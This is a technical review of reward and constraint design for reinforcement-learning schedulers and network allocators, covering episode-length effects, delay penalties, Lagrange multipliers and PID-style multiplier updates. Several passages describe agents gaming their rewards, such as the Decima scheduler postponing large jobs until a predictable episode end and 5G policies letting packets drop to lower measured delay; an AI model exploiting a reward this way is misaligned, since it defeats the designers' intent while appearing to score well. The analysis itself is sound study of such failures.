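A request can also go uncounted because the training episode ends. Mao and colleagues encountered this problem with Decima, their scheduler for data-processing clusters. They wanted to train it on a continuous stream of jobs, but an untrained agent schedules badly and soon builds up a huge backlog. Training on that backlog is wasteful because a reasonable policy would never create it. They therefore started with short episodes and lengthened them as the agent improved.

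If the episodes ended at a predictable time, the agent learned to put off certain large jobs until then. It received no penalty for jobs left unfinished at the end, so this was the best strategy for a fixed period. In actual use, jobs keep arriving with no end point, so some large jobs waited indefinitely.

The incentive arises in a small example where a server cannot interrupt a job once it has started. A 4-second job is waiting at second 0, and a 1-second job arrives at seconds 0, 2, 4 and so on. The best time to start the long job is second 1, after the first short job, although this delays several later short jobs.

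| Episode ends at | Total penalty if the long job runs at second 1 | Total penalty if it never runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Second 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Second 12 | 17 | 18 |

If the episode ends at second 10, the agent scores higher by never running the long job, but without that cutoff it would keep losing a point every second the job went unrun.

Mao and colleagues solved the problem by drawing the length of each episode from an exponential distribution. This distribution is memoryless, meaning that the expected time remaining is the same however long the episode has lasted, so the agent cannot predict when the episode will end. In the example, if episodes end at random after 10 seconds on average, running the long job at second 1 reduces the expected penalty by about 2.6 points. Delaying the job until the next gap does not help, because the agent would then face the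 same choice.

A random ending of this kind affects expected rewards in the same way as discounting: later seconds count less because the episode may end before them. If the average episode in the example were shorter than about 5.6 seconds, the agent would again do better by leaving the long job unfinished. Average episode length therefore matters too, and in Decima's training it grew to a few hundred job arrivals.

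### Delays and lost packets in 5G scheduling

In *Performance Evaluation of 5G Delay-Sensitive Single-Carrier Multi-User Downlink Scheduling*, Omer, Malandra and colleagues measured how much a delay-based reward can increase packet loss. In their simulation, a base station sends data to one of two users each millisecond. Each user has a buffer for ten packets, and packets that arrive when it is full are lost. Omer and colleagues calculated the optimal policy for each reward exactly, without a neural network, so differences between the policies come from the rewards, not from imperfect training.

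Four of the rewards penalise delay through the packets in each buffer. The first uses the number of packets, the second the change in that number, the third the number left after transmission, and the fourth the number divided by the user's arrival rate. Dividing by the arrival rate is meant to correct for the extra weight that heavy users get in a plain count. A fifth reward ignores delay and counts the packets transmitted. Each reward can also include a penalty α for every lost packet. The table shows the results at a high load without this penalty.

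| Channels and traffic of the two users | Average delay under the four delay-based rewards, compared with the transmission reward | Packets lost, compared with the transmission reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same channels, same traffic | 7.6–8.1% lower | 58–63% more |
| Same channels, different traffic | 4.8–7.5% lower | 85–150% more |
| Different channels, same traffic | 2.6–3.1% lower | 127–157% more |
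| Different channels, different traffic | 1.4–2.2% lower | 124–201% more |

Policies trained with the delay-based rewards slightly reduced delay but lost many more packets. Omer and colleagues explain that, unless drops are penalized, a policy can lower the total delay by letting more packets drop. Once a user's buffer is full, the plain count adds ten points per step to the penalty, no matter how many more packets the user loses. This may be why losses increased more when one user had a worse channel, since neglecting that user frees more capacity for the other.

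The reward without a delay term kept delays almost as short because each user's buffer has room for only ten packets. Delays can't become very long in a buffer that small, and transmitting as many packets as possible is equivalent to losing as few as possible. With very large buffers, any policy that kept up with arrivals would lose few packets and transmit about the same number in the long run, so the reward would do little to shorten delays. Omer and colleagues leave larger buffers and more users to future work.

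They also tried penalties of 20 to 100 points per lost packet. Under the delay-based rewards, higher penalties reduced losses but lengthened delays, so the penalty needed tuning. The reward based on changes in the buffer was much more sensitive to the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.98, this reward gives future buffer contents only 1 − 0.98 = 1/50 of the weight they have in the plain count, so the same penalty has about 50 times as much influence.

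## Can a fixed penalty in the reward stand in for a constraint?

A fixed penalty can replace a constraint if the designer finds the right weight for it and the load then stays the same. With the wrong weight, the agent either breaks the limit or stays further inside it than necessary, which wastes performance. A penalty on only the part of a delay above the limit works over a much wider range of weights than a penalty on the whole delay.

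The formal version of the task is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem with one reward to maximise and limits on one or more expected costs. A designer who uses a fixed penalty drops the limits and trains the agent on

penalised reward = reward − c · penalty

where the penalty coefficient c is a number that the designer picks before training. Any standard learning algorithm can then handle the problem.

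### What the penalty measures

In the two-user example, suppose the light user's average delay, W_2, must not exceed 0.6 seconds. The split with the lowest total latency gives this user a delay of 1 second. The designer could penalise the delay itself (c·W_2), the excess over the limit (c·max(0, W_2 − 0.6)), or any violation equally (c whenever W_2 is above 0.6). The rest of the reward is still minus the average number of requests in the system. The table shows the light user's delay under the best policy for each reward.

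| Coefficient c | Penalty on the delay | Penalty on the excess | Penalty on the fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.91 s | 0.91 s | 1.00 s |
| 1 | 0.78 s | 0.78 s | 0.60 s |
| 3.59 | 0.60 s | 0.60 s | 0.60 s |
| 10 | 0.48 s | 0.60 s | 0.60 s |

Subtracting a penalty of c·W_2 from the reward raises the weight on the light user's delay, W_2, from 1 to 1 + c, as if that user sent 1 + c requests per second. By the square-root rule, the heavy and light users then get spare capacity in the ratio 3 : √(1 + c). A coefficient of 3.59 meets the 0.6-second limit on W_2 exactly, with a mean delay of 0.446 seconds over all requests. A coefficient of 10 pushes W_2 below the limit and raises the mean to 0.52 seconds. Subtracting c·(W_2 − 0.6) instead would give the same split for any given c, because it only adds a constant to the reward.

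When the penalty applies only to the excess delay, every coefficient from 3.59 upwards gives the same result, because the penalty is zero once the delay falls to 0.6 seconds.

Suppose the reward subtracts a fixed penalty c for any violation, regardless of its size. Meeting the limit adds 0.457 requests to the average number in the system, so the agent complies only if c is above 0.457. Learning is harder with this penalty because partial improvements don't reduce it. For example, the agent incurs the same penalty at a delay of 0.7 seconds as at 1 second. The penalty also fails when the limit can't be met. If spare capacity were only 1.6 units, even giving all of it to the light user would not be enough. The agent would incur the penalty whatever it did, so it would return to the split with the lowest total latency, and the light user would wait 2.5 seconds. A penalty of 20 on the excess delay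 would hold that wait to 1.03 seconds.

The right coefficient also changes with the load. If the designer sets the coefficient of a delay penalty to 3.59 and the total capacity then changes while the traffic stays the same, 3.59 may no longer be right.

| Spare capacity | Light user's delay with c = 3.59 | Coefficient needed for 0.6 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.48 s | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.60 s | 3.59 |
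| 3 | 0.80 s | 13.1 |
| 2 | 1.20 s | 224 |

At c = 3.59, the light user gets 42% of the spare capacity, regardless of how much there is. The coefficient therefore fixes the ratio between the two users' delays at 1.4, but the delays themselves still rise and fall with the load. A penalty of 20 on the excess would keep the light user's delay at 0.6 seconds in the first three rows, but not in the last.

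These results for penalising the excess and the fact of violation assume that the penalty applies to the long-run average delay. But an agent receives its reward step by step, and that average can't be observed in a single step. A designer can instead penalise each request for the time it takes beyond 0.6 seconds. In the M/M/1 model, however, 37% of the light user's requests take longer than 0.6 seconds even when the average is exactly 0.6, so the agent can still reduce this penalty by shortening delays after the average meets the limit. Only a coefficient of about 4.9 gives an average of 0.6 seconds, and larger ones again push it lower than the limit requires.

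### Two published designs

Akyıldız and Mahdavifar (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Aided Strategies for Big Data Offloading in Vehicular Networks*, penalise each violation by a fixed amount, regardless of its size. In their simulation, a group of cars uploads camera data to a base station. Each car can send its data directly or through a leader car, which removes duplicates before uploading it. The reward in each one-second slot is the negative of the total time, or of the total energy, that the cars and the leader need, minus a fixed λ for every car that exceeds its 1-second limit and for every car that exceeds its 1-joule limit. The paper's table of simulation parameters lists both limits but no value for λ.

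A car that needs 1.01 seconds incurs the same penalty λ as one that needs 2 seconds, although the time term still penalises the slower car more. The energy limit adds little because a car transmits with at most 0.2 watts on each of two links, so it needs at least 2.5 seconds of transmission to use 1 joule, well past the time limit.

Training ends an episode when a car exceeds a limit, so the agent avoids all later penalties, as in the waste-sorting simulator. This makes the value of λ matter more. The trained agents' time penalties came to about one point per slot over 30 slots, so if λ were below roughly 25, an agent could gain by breaking a limit early.

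Saraiva, Braga and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for QoS-Constrained Resource Allocation in Multiservice Networks*, base the penalty on the size of the violation and need no coefficient. Their agents assign six blocks of radio spectrum to four users on two service plans. Each user needs a minimum data rate, and each plan must satisfy a minimum number of its users. If both plans do, the reward is the total data rate. Otherwise, the algorithm adds up the relative shortfalls of the unsatisfied users in every plan that misses its minimum, such as −0.2 for a user who gets 400 of the 500 kilobits per second they need, and divides the sum by the total data rate. The resulting reward is always negative, but a higher data rate brings it closer to zero.

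Every allocation that meets the requirements thus gets a positive reward and every other allocation gets a negative one, so no gain in data rate can make up for a violation. This ranking is reliable here because Saraiva and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agents consider only the immediate reward for each allocation. If rewards added up over many steps, a large data rate in one step could outweigh a small negative reward in another.

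At the most demanding service level, the system failed to find a permissible allocation less than 0.1% of the time, compared with about 7% and 10% for two hand-written methods. But it ran ten independently initialised copies of the agents in parallel and kept the best result, so the reward accounts for only part of the difference.

### Cases where no coefficient works

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. They mean penalties on the constrained quantity itself and exempt penalties on the amount of violation, which they consider a principled classical method.

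They argue that a suitable coefficient may not exist. In their example, the task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, here 0.6. Since cos x falls as x grows, the best choice is the largest x the limit allows, where sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8.

The penalised version minimises cos x + c·sin x. This function rises to a single peak and then falls, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x is 1, worse than the 0.8 achievable within the limit. No coefficient leads to the correct answer. In theory, the coefficient should be the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable objective worsens as the limit tightens, which is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 here.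 With that coefficient, the correct answer is the function's maximum, and so the worst choice in the range.

The fixed penalty fails in the sin x example because each tightening of the limit worsens the objective by less than the one before. Tightening the limit from 1 to 0.8 raises the lowest achievable cos x by 0.6, but going from 0.8 to 0.6 raises it by only another 0.2. A penalty coefficient large enough to make the first step worthwhile therefore makes all the later steps worthwhile too. The two-user example has the opposite, convex shape. Lowering the light user's delay from 1 second to 0.8 adds 0.07 requests to the system, and going from 0.8 to 0.6 adds 0.38. When each step adds more than the one before, every limit has a coefficient that will produce it.

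A penalty on the excess does solve the cosine problem. The minimum of cos x + c·max(0, sin x − 0.6) is at the correct answer for any c above 2.

Unlike in the cosine example, a policy in reinforcement learning can make random choices. An agent that alternates at random between two policies can achieve any average of their results, which makes the set of achievable trade-offs convex. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that for a CMDP, some coefficient therefore makes the highest penalised return equal the best return within the limits. But many policies can share that penalised return, including some that break the limits.

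This happens in the two-user example if the server can divide its capacity only in whole units. The agent can give the light user 2 units, for a light-user delay of 1 second and 4 requests in the system, or 3 units, for a delay of 0.5 seconds and 5 requests in the system. The best policy that keeps the light user's average delay to 0.6 seconds uses the first split 20% of the time and the second 80%, in long blocks, and averages 4.8 requests in the system. But the agent always chooses the first split if the coefficient on the light user's delay is below 2, and always the second if it is above 2. At exactly 2, both splits and every mixture of them score −6, so the reward does not favor the right mixture. The loss is small here, because always using the second split meets the limit and raises the mean delay over all requests only from 0.48 to 0.50 seconds.

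Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which fixed weights fail completely. An agent moves between three places. From the middle it must go left or right, and from either side it can stay or return to the middle. It has to spend at least a third of its time on each side and as much as possible in the middle. It can achieve this by choosing between the available moves with equal probability, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

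Suppose instead that the agent receives 1 point per step in the middle and a fixed number of points per step on each side. If both sides are worth less than 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little time for the two sides together. If one side is worth more than 1 and more than the other side, the agent stays on that side forever. If the middle and both sides are all worth 1, every policy scores the same.

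*ReLOAD* (2023) calls the hope that one fixed set of weights can stand in for constraints the "scalarization fallacy". Some CMDPs can only be solved by a randomized policy, whereas a problem with a single fixed reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. The paper notes that a fixed weighting does come close to the right policy when the limits are near the highest or lowest achievable value, because one part of the reward then dominates.

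### The cost of finding a coefficient

Even where a good coefficient exists, the designer has to find it, and each attempt requires a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues trained an image classifier to use at most 50% of its connections by penalizing the share in use. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% in use, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. They then repeatedly halved the interval between the two coefficients on a logarithmic scale, and after five more runs reached 50.5%, within their tolerance of one percentage point. Seven training runs of the cluster scheduler DeepRM would have taken 14 million simulated episodes.

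Ramirez and colleagues add that overshooting reduces performance. This experiment doesn't support that, since training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, but their second experiment does. In it, a simple classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. They tried 20 coefficients from 0 to 100, and none brought the average within a percentage point of 70%.

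| Coefficient | Average probability | Training accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.46 | 51% | 99.75% |
| 1 | 54% | 99.5% |
| 2.15 | 75% | 74% |
| 4.6 | 89% | 50% |

A method that adjusts the coefficient during training reached 70% at an accuracy of 84%. The step size of the adjustments still has to be chosen, but 15 of the 20 values tried worked. The coefficient settled at 1.83, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a fixed value that works, so the experiment shows only that the useful range is narrow.

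They also object that a penalty turns a requirement into something the agent may trade away. Anyone can check whether a stated limit is met, but a coefficient states no limit, and lowering it can pass for routine tuning. In the two-user example, lowering c from 3.59 to 1 reduces the mean delay from 0.446 to 0.409 seconds. Someone who saw only the mean would approve the change, although the light user now waits 0.78 seconds.

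### When a penalty is good enough

Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences, where more of something is worse but no particular level is unacceptable. Power consumption is often like this. A designer who can say how many seconds of delay a joule is worth can use that exchange rate as the penalty coefficient and does not need a limit. Penalties are also justified in convex problems if the designer knows the right coefficient. They are easy to use and often produce acceptable results after moderate tuning.

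Constrained methods can also oscillate or diverge. On the cosine problem, the simplest version, which raises the coefficient while the limit is broken and lowers it otherwise, fails to converge without extra damping. A model can also meet a requirement on its training data but break it in use. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties don't solve these problems and only shift the difficulty to choosing the coefficient. Their experiments come from supervised learning, so they are weaker evidence about how much tuning a scheduler would need. The arithmetic of the two-user example suggests that a changing load makes the coefficient harder to tune.

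Sometimes a designer can calculate safe weights in advance. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) derives bounds on the weights. Within these bounds, the best policy that satisfies the constraints also has the highest return. In the proof, a policy that succeeds without breaking a constraint receives a bonus and no penalties. The bounds keep the weight on running costs small enough that at least one such policy has a positive return, while every policy that fails or breaks a constraint has a return of zero or less. The reward of Saraiva and colleagues relies on the same separation. The approach works only if some policy can satisfy the constraints and the designer knows roughly how large its running costs are.

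### How a bonus changes the penalties

Many rewards combine a penalty for late tasks with a bonus for on-time ones. In *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum*, Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru (2026) prove that the bonus changes the relative weight of different task types. In their model, one task arrives per step, and the agent sends it to a nearby server or a distant cloud. Critical tasks must finish within 50 milliseconds and analytics tasks within 90. The operator considers a late critical task five times as bad as a late analytics task, so it sets penalties of 10 and 2. Each on-time task earns a bonus β of 1.

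Let m be 1 if a task is late and 0 if it is on time, and let w be the penalty for its class. The task's reward is

β(1 − m) − w·m = β − (w + β)·m

The agent can't influence how many tasks arrive, so the β at the start of the right-hand side adds the same amount to the return under every policy. Only the second term affects which policy is best. It subtracts w + β for each late task, because the agent incurs the penalty and also misses the bonus. The penalties of 10 and 2 therefore act as 11 and 3, and their ratio falls from 5 to 3.7.

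This can reverse a decision. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, one policy delivers a single critical task late and another delivers four analytics tasks late. The operator's weights give the first policy a penalty of 10 and the second a penalty of 8, so the second is better. The rewards are 99 − 10 = 89 and 96 − 8 = 88, so training favors the first.

The remedy is to subtract the bonus from the penalties in advance. If the operator's weight for class c is e_c and the share of tasks in that class is p_c, the corrected penalty is

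w_c = α·e_c − β, with α = (w̄ + β) / Σ p_c·e_c

where w̄ is the average penalty that the designer wants to keep. In the example, half the tasks are critical, so Σ p_c·e_c and w̄ are both 6, and α is 7/6. The corrected penalties are 10.67 and 1.33. With the bonus added, they act as 11.67 and 2.33, which restores the ratio of 5. Dropping the bonus and using 10 and 2 would rank the outcomes in the same way.

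If the operator's weights are very unequal, the smaller corrected penalty can be negative. At a ratio of 50 and the same average, a late analytics task would earn about 0.73 points. This is harmless because one that finishes on time earns 1.

If all classes have the same penalty, the bonus only changes the scale. The distortion therefore affects only designs that set different penalties to protect important tasks. Golla and colleagues identify one such design, a 2026 scheduler by Yamsani and Chenna Reddy that adds a success term to penalties that differ between Gold, Silver and Bronze service. The effect can be small. In exact calculations, uncorrected penalties raised the operator's cost by 1% to 10%, depending on the system. The proof assumes no discounting and a mix of tasks that the agent can't change, so it would not cover an agent that can refuse tasks before they are counted.

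### Which added rewards are harmless?

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, answered the general question of which extra rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s. When the system moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a run, these extras cancel. Each state's potential enters the sum once with a plus sign, when the system arrives there, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The agent does not choose the first state, and the last term vanishes if the designer sets the potential at the end to zero. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward can change the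 optimal policy in some problems (multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is always safe).

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the extra rewards must add up to zero over any loop that leaves a state and returns to it. Otherwise the agent could gain extra reward by repeating the loop. The bonus for punctual tasks fails this test because queues can fill and empty again while the agent collects a point for each punctual task. The theorem doesn't imply that such a bonus always does damage, and it does none when all classes have equal penalties.

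The theorem also explains why the reward for changes in the buffer in the 5G study by Omer and colleagues gave later buffer contents so little weight. If B and B′ are the numbers of packets in the buffer before and after a step, the reward B − B′ equals (B − γB′) − (1 − γ)B′. The first term is a potential difference with Φ = −B, so it does not affect the best policy. The second term is the ordinary buffer penalty multiplied by 1 − γ.

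A penalty that replaces a constraint is meant to change the optimal policy, so it can't be potential-based shaping, which leaves that policy unchanged. Suppose a designer assigns a potential of −5 to every state in which the light user's queue is too long. Without discounting, the agent loses 5 points when the queue becomes too long and gets them back when it is no longer too long, however long the user has waited.

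Potential-based rewards can speed up learning. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given these rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one that instead starts with suitably adjusted estimates of how good each action is.

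## How can the agent learn the size of the penalty during training?

The agent can start with no penalty and adjust the penalty's weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, as it trains. It raises the weight while a limit is broken and lowers it while the limit is met with a margin. This avoids the search for a fixed coefficient, but the weight tends to overshoot. In some problems no single weight produces a policy that meets the limits, so the adjustments must continue while the system is in use.

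### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

The standard treatment of constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected cost, added up in the same way, and d is the limit on that cost, the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

*Secure Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Wireless MEC Networks* (Hao, Yeoh and colleagues, 2023) minimises processing latency in edge computing, subject to a limit on the probability that a request is denied. Because of this limit, the agent can't keep shortening delays by refusing more requests, and the designer doesn't have to decide how many seconds of waiting a refusal is worth.

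Reward and cost can be discounted sums or long-run averages, and the choice affects what the limit guarantees. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) note in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the same limit on average cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight. A policy that gives a user a delay of 0.4 seconds for 100 steps and 0.9 seconds after that has a discounted average of 0.58 seconds, which satisfies a limit of 0.6, but its long-run average is 0.9 seconds.

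The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraint into one number:

L(π, μ) = J(π) − μ · (J_C(π) − d)

Here μ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. For any fixed μ, maximising L is the same as training with a fixed penalty on the cost, so standard algorithms still apply. Training alternates between two updates:

θ ← θ + η · ∇(J − μJ_C)

μ ← max(0, μ + κ · (J_C − d))

The agent can learn the penalty weight, or multiplier, through two updates. The first improves the policy's parameters θ under the current weight. The second raises the weight in proportion to how far the measured cost exceeds the limit, or lowers it in proportion to how far the cost falls below the limit. The weight has to change more slowly than the policy, because otherwise the measured cost would reflect a policy that had not yet adapted to the current weight.

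In the two-user example with the limit of 0.6 seconds on the light user's average delay, the best split for a given μ gives that user a delay of 1/4 + 3/(4√(1 + μ)) seconds. In the table, μ starts at 0, the step size κ is 5, and we assume that training finds the best split before each update.

| Updates so far | Multiplier μ | Light user's delay | Next change in μ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 s | +2.00 |
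| 1 | 2.00 | 0.683 s | +0.42 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 0.656 s | +0.28 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 0.640 s | +0.20 |
| 10 | 3.42 | 0.607 s | +0.03 |
| Limit | 3.59 | 0.600 s | 0 |

The multiplier rises toward 3.59, the coefficient a designer would otherwise have to find by trial and error. Because it stays below that value, the light user's delay exceeds the limit throughout.

A larger step size makes the multiplier settle faster up to a point, but above about 52 it never settles. At 60, the multiplier alternates between 1.9 and 7.3, and the delay alternates between 0.69 and 0.51 seconds. The two delays still average exactly 0.6 seconds, because the multiplier can only return to the same value if the excess delay and the slack cancel. The swings raise the average number of requests in the system from 4.46 to 4.57.

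### Learned multipliers in deep reinforcement learning

A deep learning agent takes only a few gradient steps between penalty updates, too few to find the best policy, and it estimates the cost from sampled episodes. Many algorithms also train a critic, a second neural network that predicts the return from each state, to make the policy updates less noisy. A critic can learn a discounted sum step by step, because the value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A limit on an average over a whole episode can't be split into steps this way.

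*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) handles this by using two versions of the cost. It trains the critic and the policy on the reward minus μ times the cost at each step, discounted as usual. It adjusts the multiplier μ using the original constraint, measured over complete episodes. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest.

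They prove that this method, RCPO, converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint, though not necessarily to the best one. The proof assumes that every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the original limit, so that a large enough multiplier always pushes the policy to one that meets the limit. The assumption fails if no policy can meet the limit, or if training can get stuck at a policy that breaks it. In the two-user example, the limit can be met, because the lowest possible delay for the light user is 0.25 seconds, well within the limit.

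Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots that had to move forward while keeping average motor torque below 25% of the maximum. They compared it with four fixed penalty coefficients. The table gives torque and reward for three of the robots.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed coefficient 0.1 | Learned multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, reward 2,990 | 13.9%, reward −0.4 | 26.7%, reward 1,547 |
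| Swimmer | 30.4%, reward 94 | 32.8%, reward 17 | 24.0%, reward 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, reward 3,364 | 13.6%, reward 824 | 25.2%, reward 592 |

The first two rows show the advantage of a learned weight. The same fixed coefficient stopped one robot from moving and failed to reduce the torque of another. But RCPO finished slightly above the limit on three of the six robots. It did badly on Walker2d, where the agent without a penalty already met the limit and earned almost six times RCPO's reward, so the right multiplier was close to zero. The comparison also favors RCPO, because the fixed coefficients were 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100, and a useful value could easily lie between them.

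A simpler version, PPO-Lagrangian, adds the multiplier update to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. Ray and colleagues introduced it in 2019 with Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that restrict hazardous events. On these tasks, it did at least as well as a more complicated constrained method.

*Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) used learned multipliers for resource allocation on real equipment. The equipment was a small mobile network hosting three slices, which are virtual networks that share the same radio spectrum, links and graphics processor. Every 15 minutes an agent divided these resources among the slices, aiming to use as little as possible while keeping each slice's average latency within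 0.6 seconds. The agent trained first in a simulator and then on the network. The system, SafeSlicing, combines multipliers for latency with a separate neural network that keeps each allocation within capacity.

| Method | Average latency | Resources used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SafeSlicing | 0.60 ± 0.03 s | 34.3% |
| RCPO | 0.70 ± 0.25 s | 42.8% |
| Fixed weights | 0.71 ± 0.16 s | 47.1% |

RCPO also learns its multipliers, yet it missed the latency limit by nearly as much as the fixed weights did, and its latency varied more, so learned multipliers alone can't explain SafeSlicing's lead. Liu and colleagues also found that a policy trained only in the simulator had higher latency on the real network, and that further training there reduced it to about 0.6 seconds. A multiplier fixed in the simulator would have been based on lower latencies than the real network's.

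### Why the multiplier overshoots

Suppose that, between multiplier updates, the policy in the two-user example moves only a fifth of the way to the best split. With the same step size of 5, the multiplier climbs to 6.5 instead of levelling off at 3.59, because it keeps rising while the delay is above the limit. The delay drops below 0.6 seconds in the ninth round and keeps falling to about 0.55. The heavy user waits longer than necessary until the multiplier comes down.

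*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this behaviour with control theory. The standard update is an integral controller, whose output depends on the sum of all past errors. It reacts late and keeps correcting after the error has gone. In one of the paper's robot tasks, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

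Their analysis treats learning as continuous motion. The parameters x follow the gradient of the Lagrangian, and the multiplier grows at a rate α times the constraint error g(x). Combining the two equations gives

ẍ + Aẋ + α · g(x) · ∇g = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls x back towards the limit, and A is the friction, which depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint. If the friction is low, x swings past the limit and back many times before it settles.

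Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term, so the penalty weight depends on the current error as well as past errors. In the equation, this adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A, which can increase the friction but never reduce it. They also add a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing and so can raise the penalty before the limit is broken, but they warn that it may cause instability. The three terms form a PID controller, a type common in industrial equipment.

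A proportional term also helps in the two-user example. If the penalty weight is the old multiplier plus 10 times the current excess delay, the light user's delay falls no lower than 0.57 seconds, rather than 0.55, and the total excess over the first eight rounds is 20% smaller.

In the robot task with the earlier oscillations, the PID controller damped them and kept the cost within its limit. Stooke and colleagues report that the method set a new state of the art in Safety Gym and worked over a wider range of settings than the standard update. However, the designer has two more coefficients to choose, and they leave the theory for choosing them to future work.

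The standard update isn't always so sensitive to the step size, and most values worked in the classifier experiment by Ramirez and colleagues. But that was supervised learning, where the data don't change with the model. A scheduler's decisions alter the queues it faces later, so a change in the multiplier takes longer to show in the measured delay.

Stooke and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs rely on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. But with a slow multiplier, the agent may go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. In a simulator this only wastes time, but on a live network users experience those violations.

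### The right multiplier may not give the right policy

D(μ) is the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach for a given μ. It is never below the best return within the limits, because a policy that respects the limits has a Lagrangian at least as high as its return. The multiplier updates search for the μ that minimizes D(μ). The duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best return within the limits.

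| Multiplier μ | D(μ) in the two-user example |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | −4.00 |
| 2 | −4.40 |
| 3.59 | −4.46 |
| 10 | −3.97 |

The best split within the limit keeps 4.46 requests in the system, which gives a return of −4.46, so the gap here is zero. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues restate a 2019 theorem by Paternain and colleagues that the gap is zero for CMDPs in general, even though the return is not a concave function of the policy.

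The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Eisen, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Learning Optimal Resource Allocations in Wireless Systems* that the gap remains small for wireless allocation if the network can closely approximate any allocation rule. Even with a small gap, training may not find the best rule. They note that alternating gradient steps lead only to a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement, as ordinary neural network training may reach only a local optimum.

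Even with perfect training and the right multiplier, the agent may learn a policy that breaks the limits. This can happen when the best permissible policy has to make random choices, because policies that break the limits may then earn the same penalized reward.

The two-user example has such a tie when the server divides its capacity in whole units. When the multiplier passes 2, the agent switches from the split that gives the light user a 1-second delay to the one that gives a 0.5-second delay, although only a mixture of the two is optimal.

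With a step size of 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.2 after a period at 1 second and falls by 0.05 after a period at 0.5 seconds. Once it reaches 2, one rise balances four falls, so the agent uses the first split in one period out of five. This mixture is optimal and gives an average delay of 0.6 seconds, but none of the individual policies is optimal. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets a split that either permanently violates the constraint or is stricter than necessary.

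Stopping the multiplier updates is worse in the monitoring problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, where the agent must spend at least a third of its time on each of two sides. Any policy frozen partway would either neglect both sides or stay on one of them forever, because the agent switches only when the multipliers change. When the multiplier for one side rises above 1 and above the other side's, the agent goes to that side and stays there. That multiplier then falls and the other one rises. In a run of 1,000 blocks of ten steps each, no block met the requirement, but the agent's average time on the first side was exactly a third.

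### Giving the multiplier to the policy

Since the switching produces the right behaviour, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to continue it after training. An ordinary training algorithm could do this only by relearning the policy each time the multipliers changed. When they tested this relearning, the policy switched about 8,000 episodes after the multiplier crossed its threshold, and the constraint violation grew in the meantime.

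Their remedy, state augmentation, gives the policy the multipliers as an input alongside the state of the system. During training, the algorithm draws multipliers at random and trains the policy to maximise the reward that uses them as weights. The policy learns a response to every set of weights, so its parameters can stay fixed after training. When the trained policy is used, the multipliers start at zero, the policy runs for a short block of steps, and the update rule then adjusts the multipliers according to the measured costs.

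The limits hold in the long run because the multiplier keeps a record of past violations. Each update adds at least κ times the excess, so after K updates

average excess ≤ μ_K / (κK)

If the multiplier stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. In the first table, the multiplier is 3.42 after ten updates with a step size of 5, so the average excess was 3.42/50 = 0.068 seconds.

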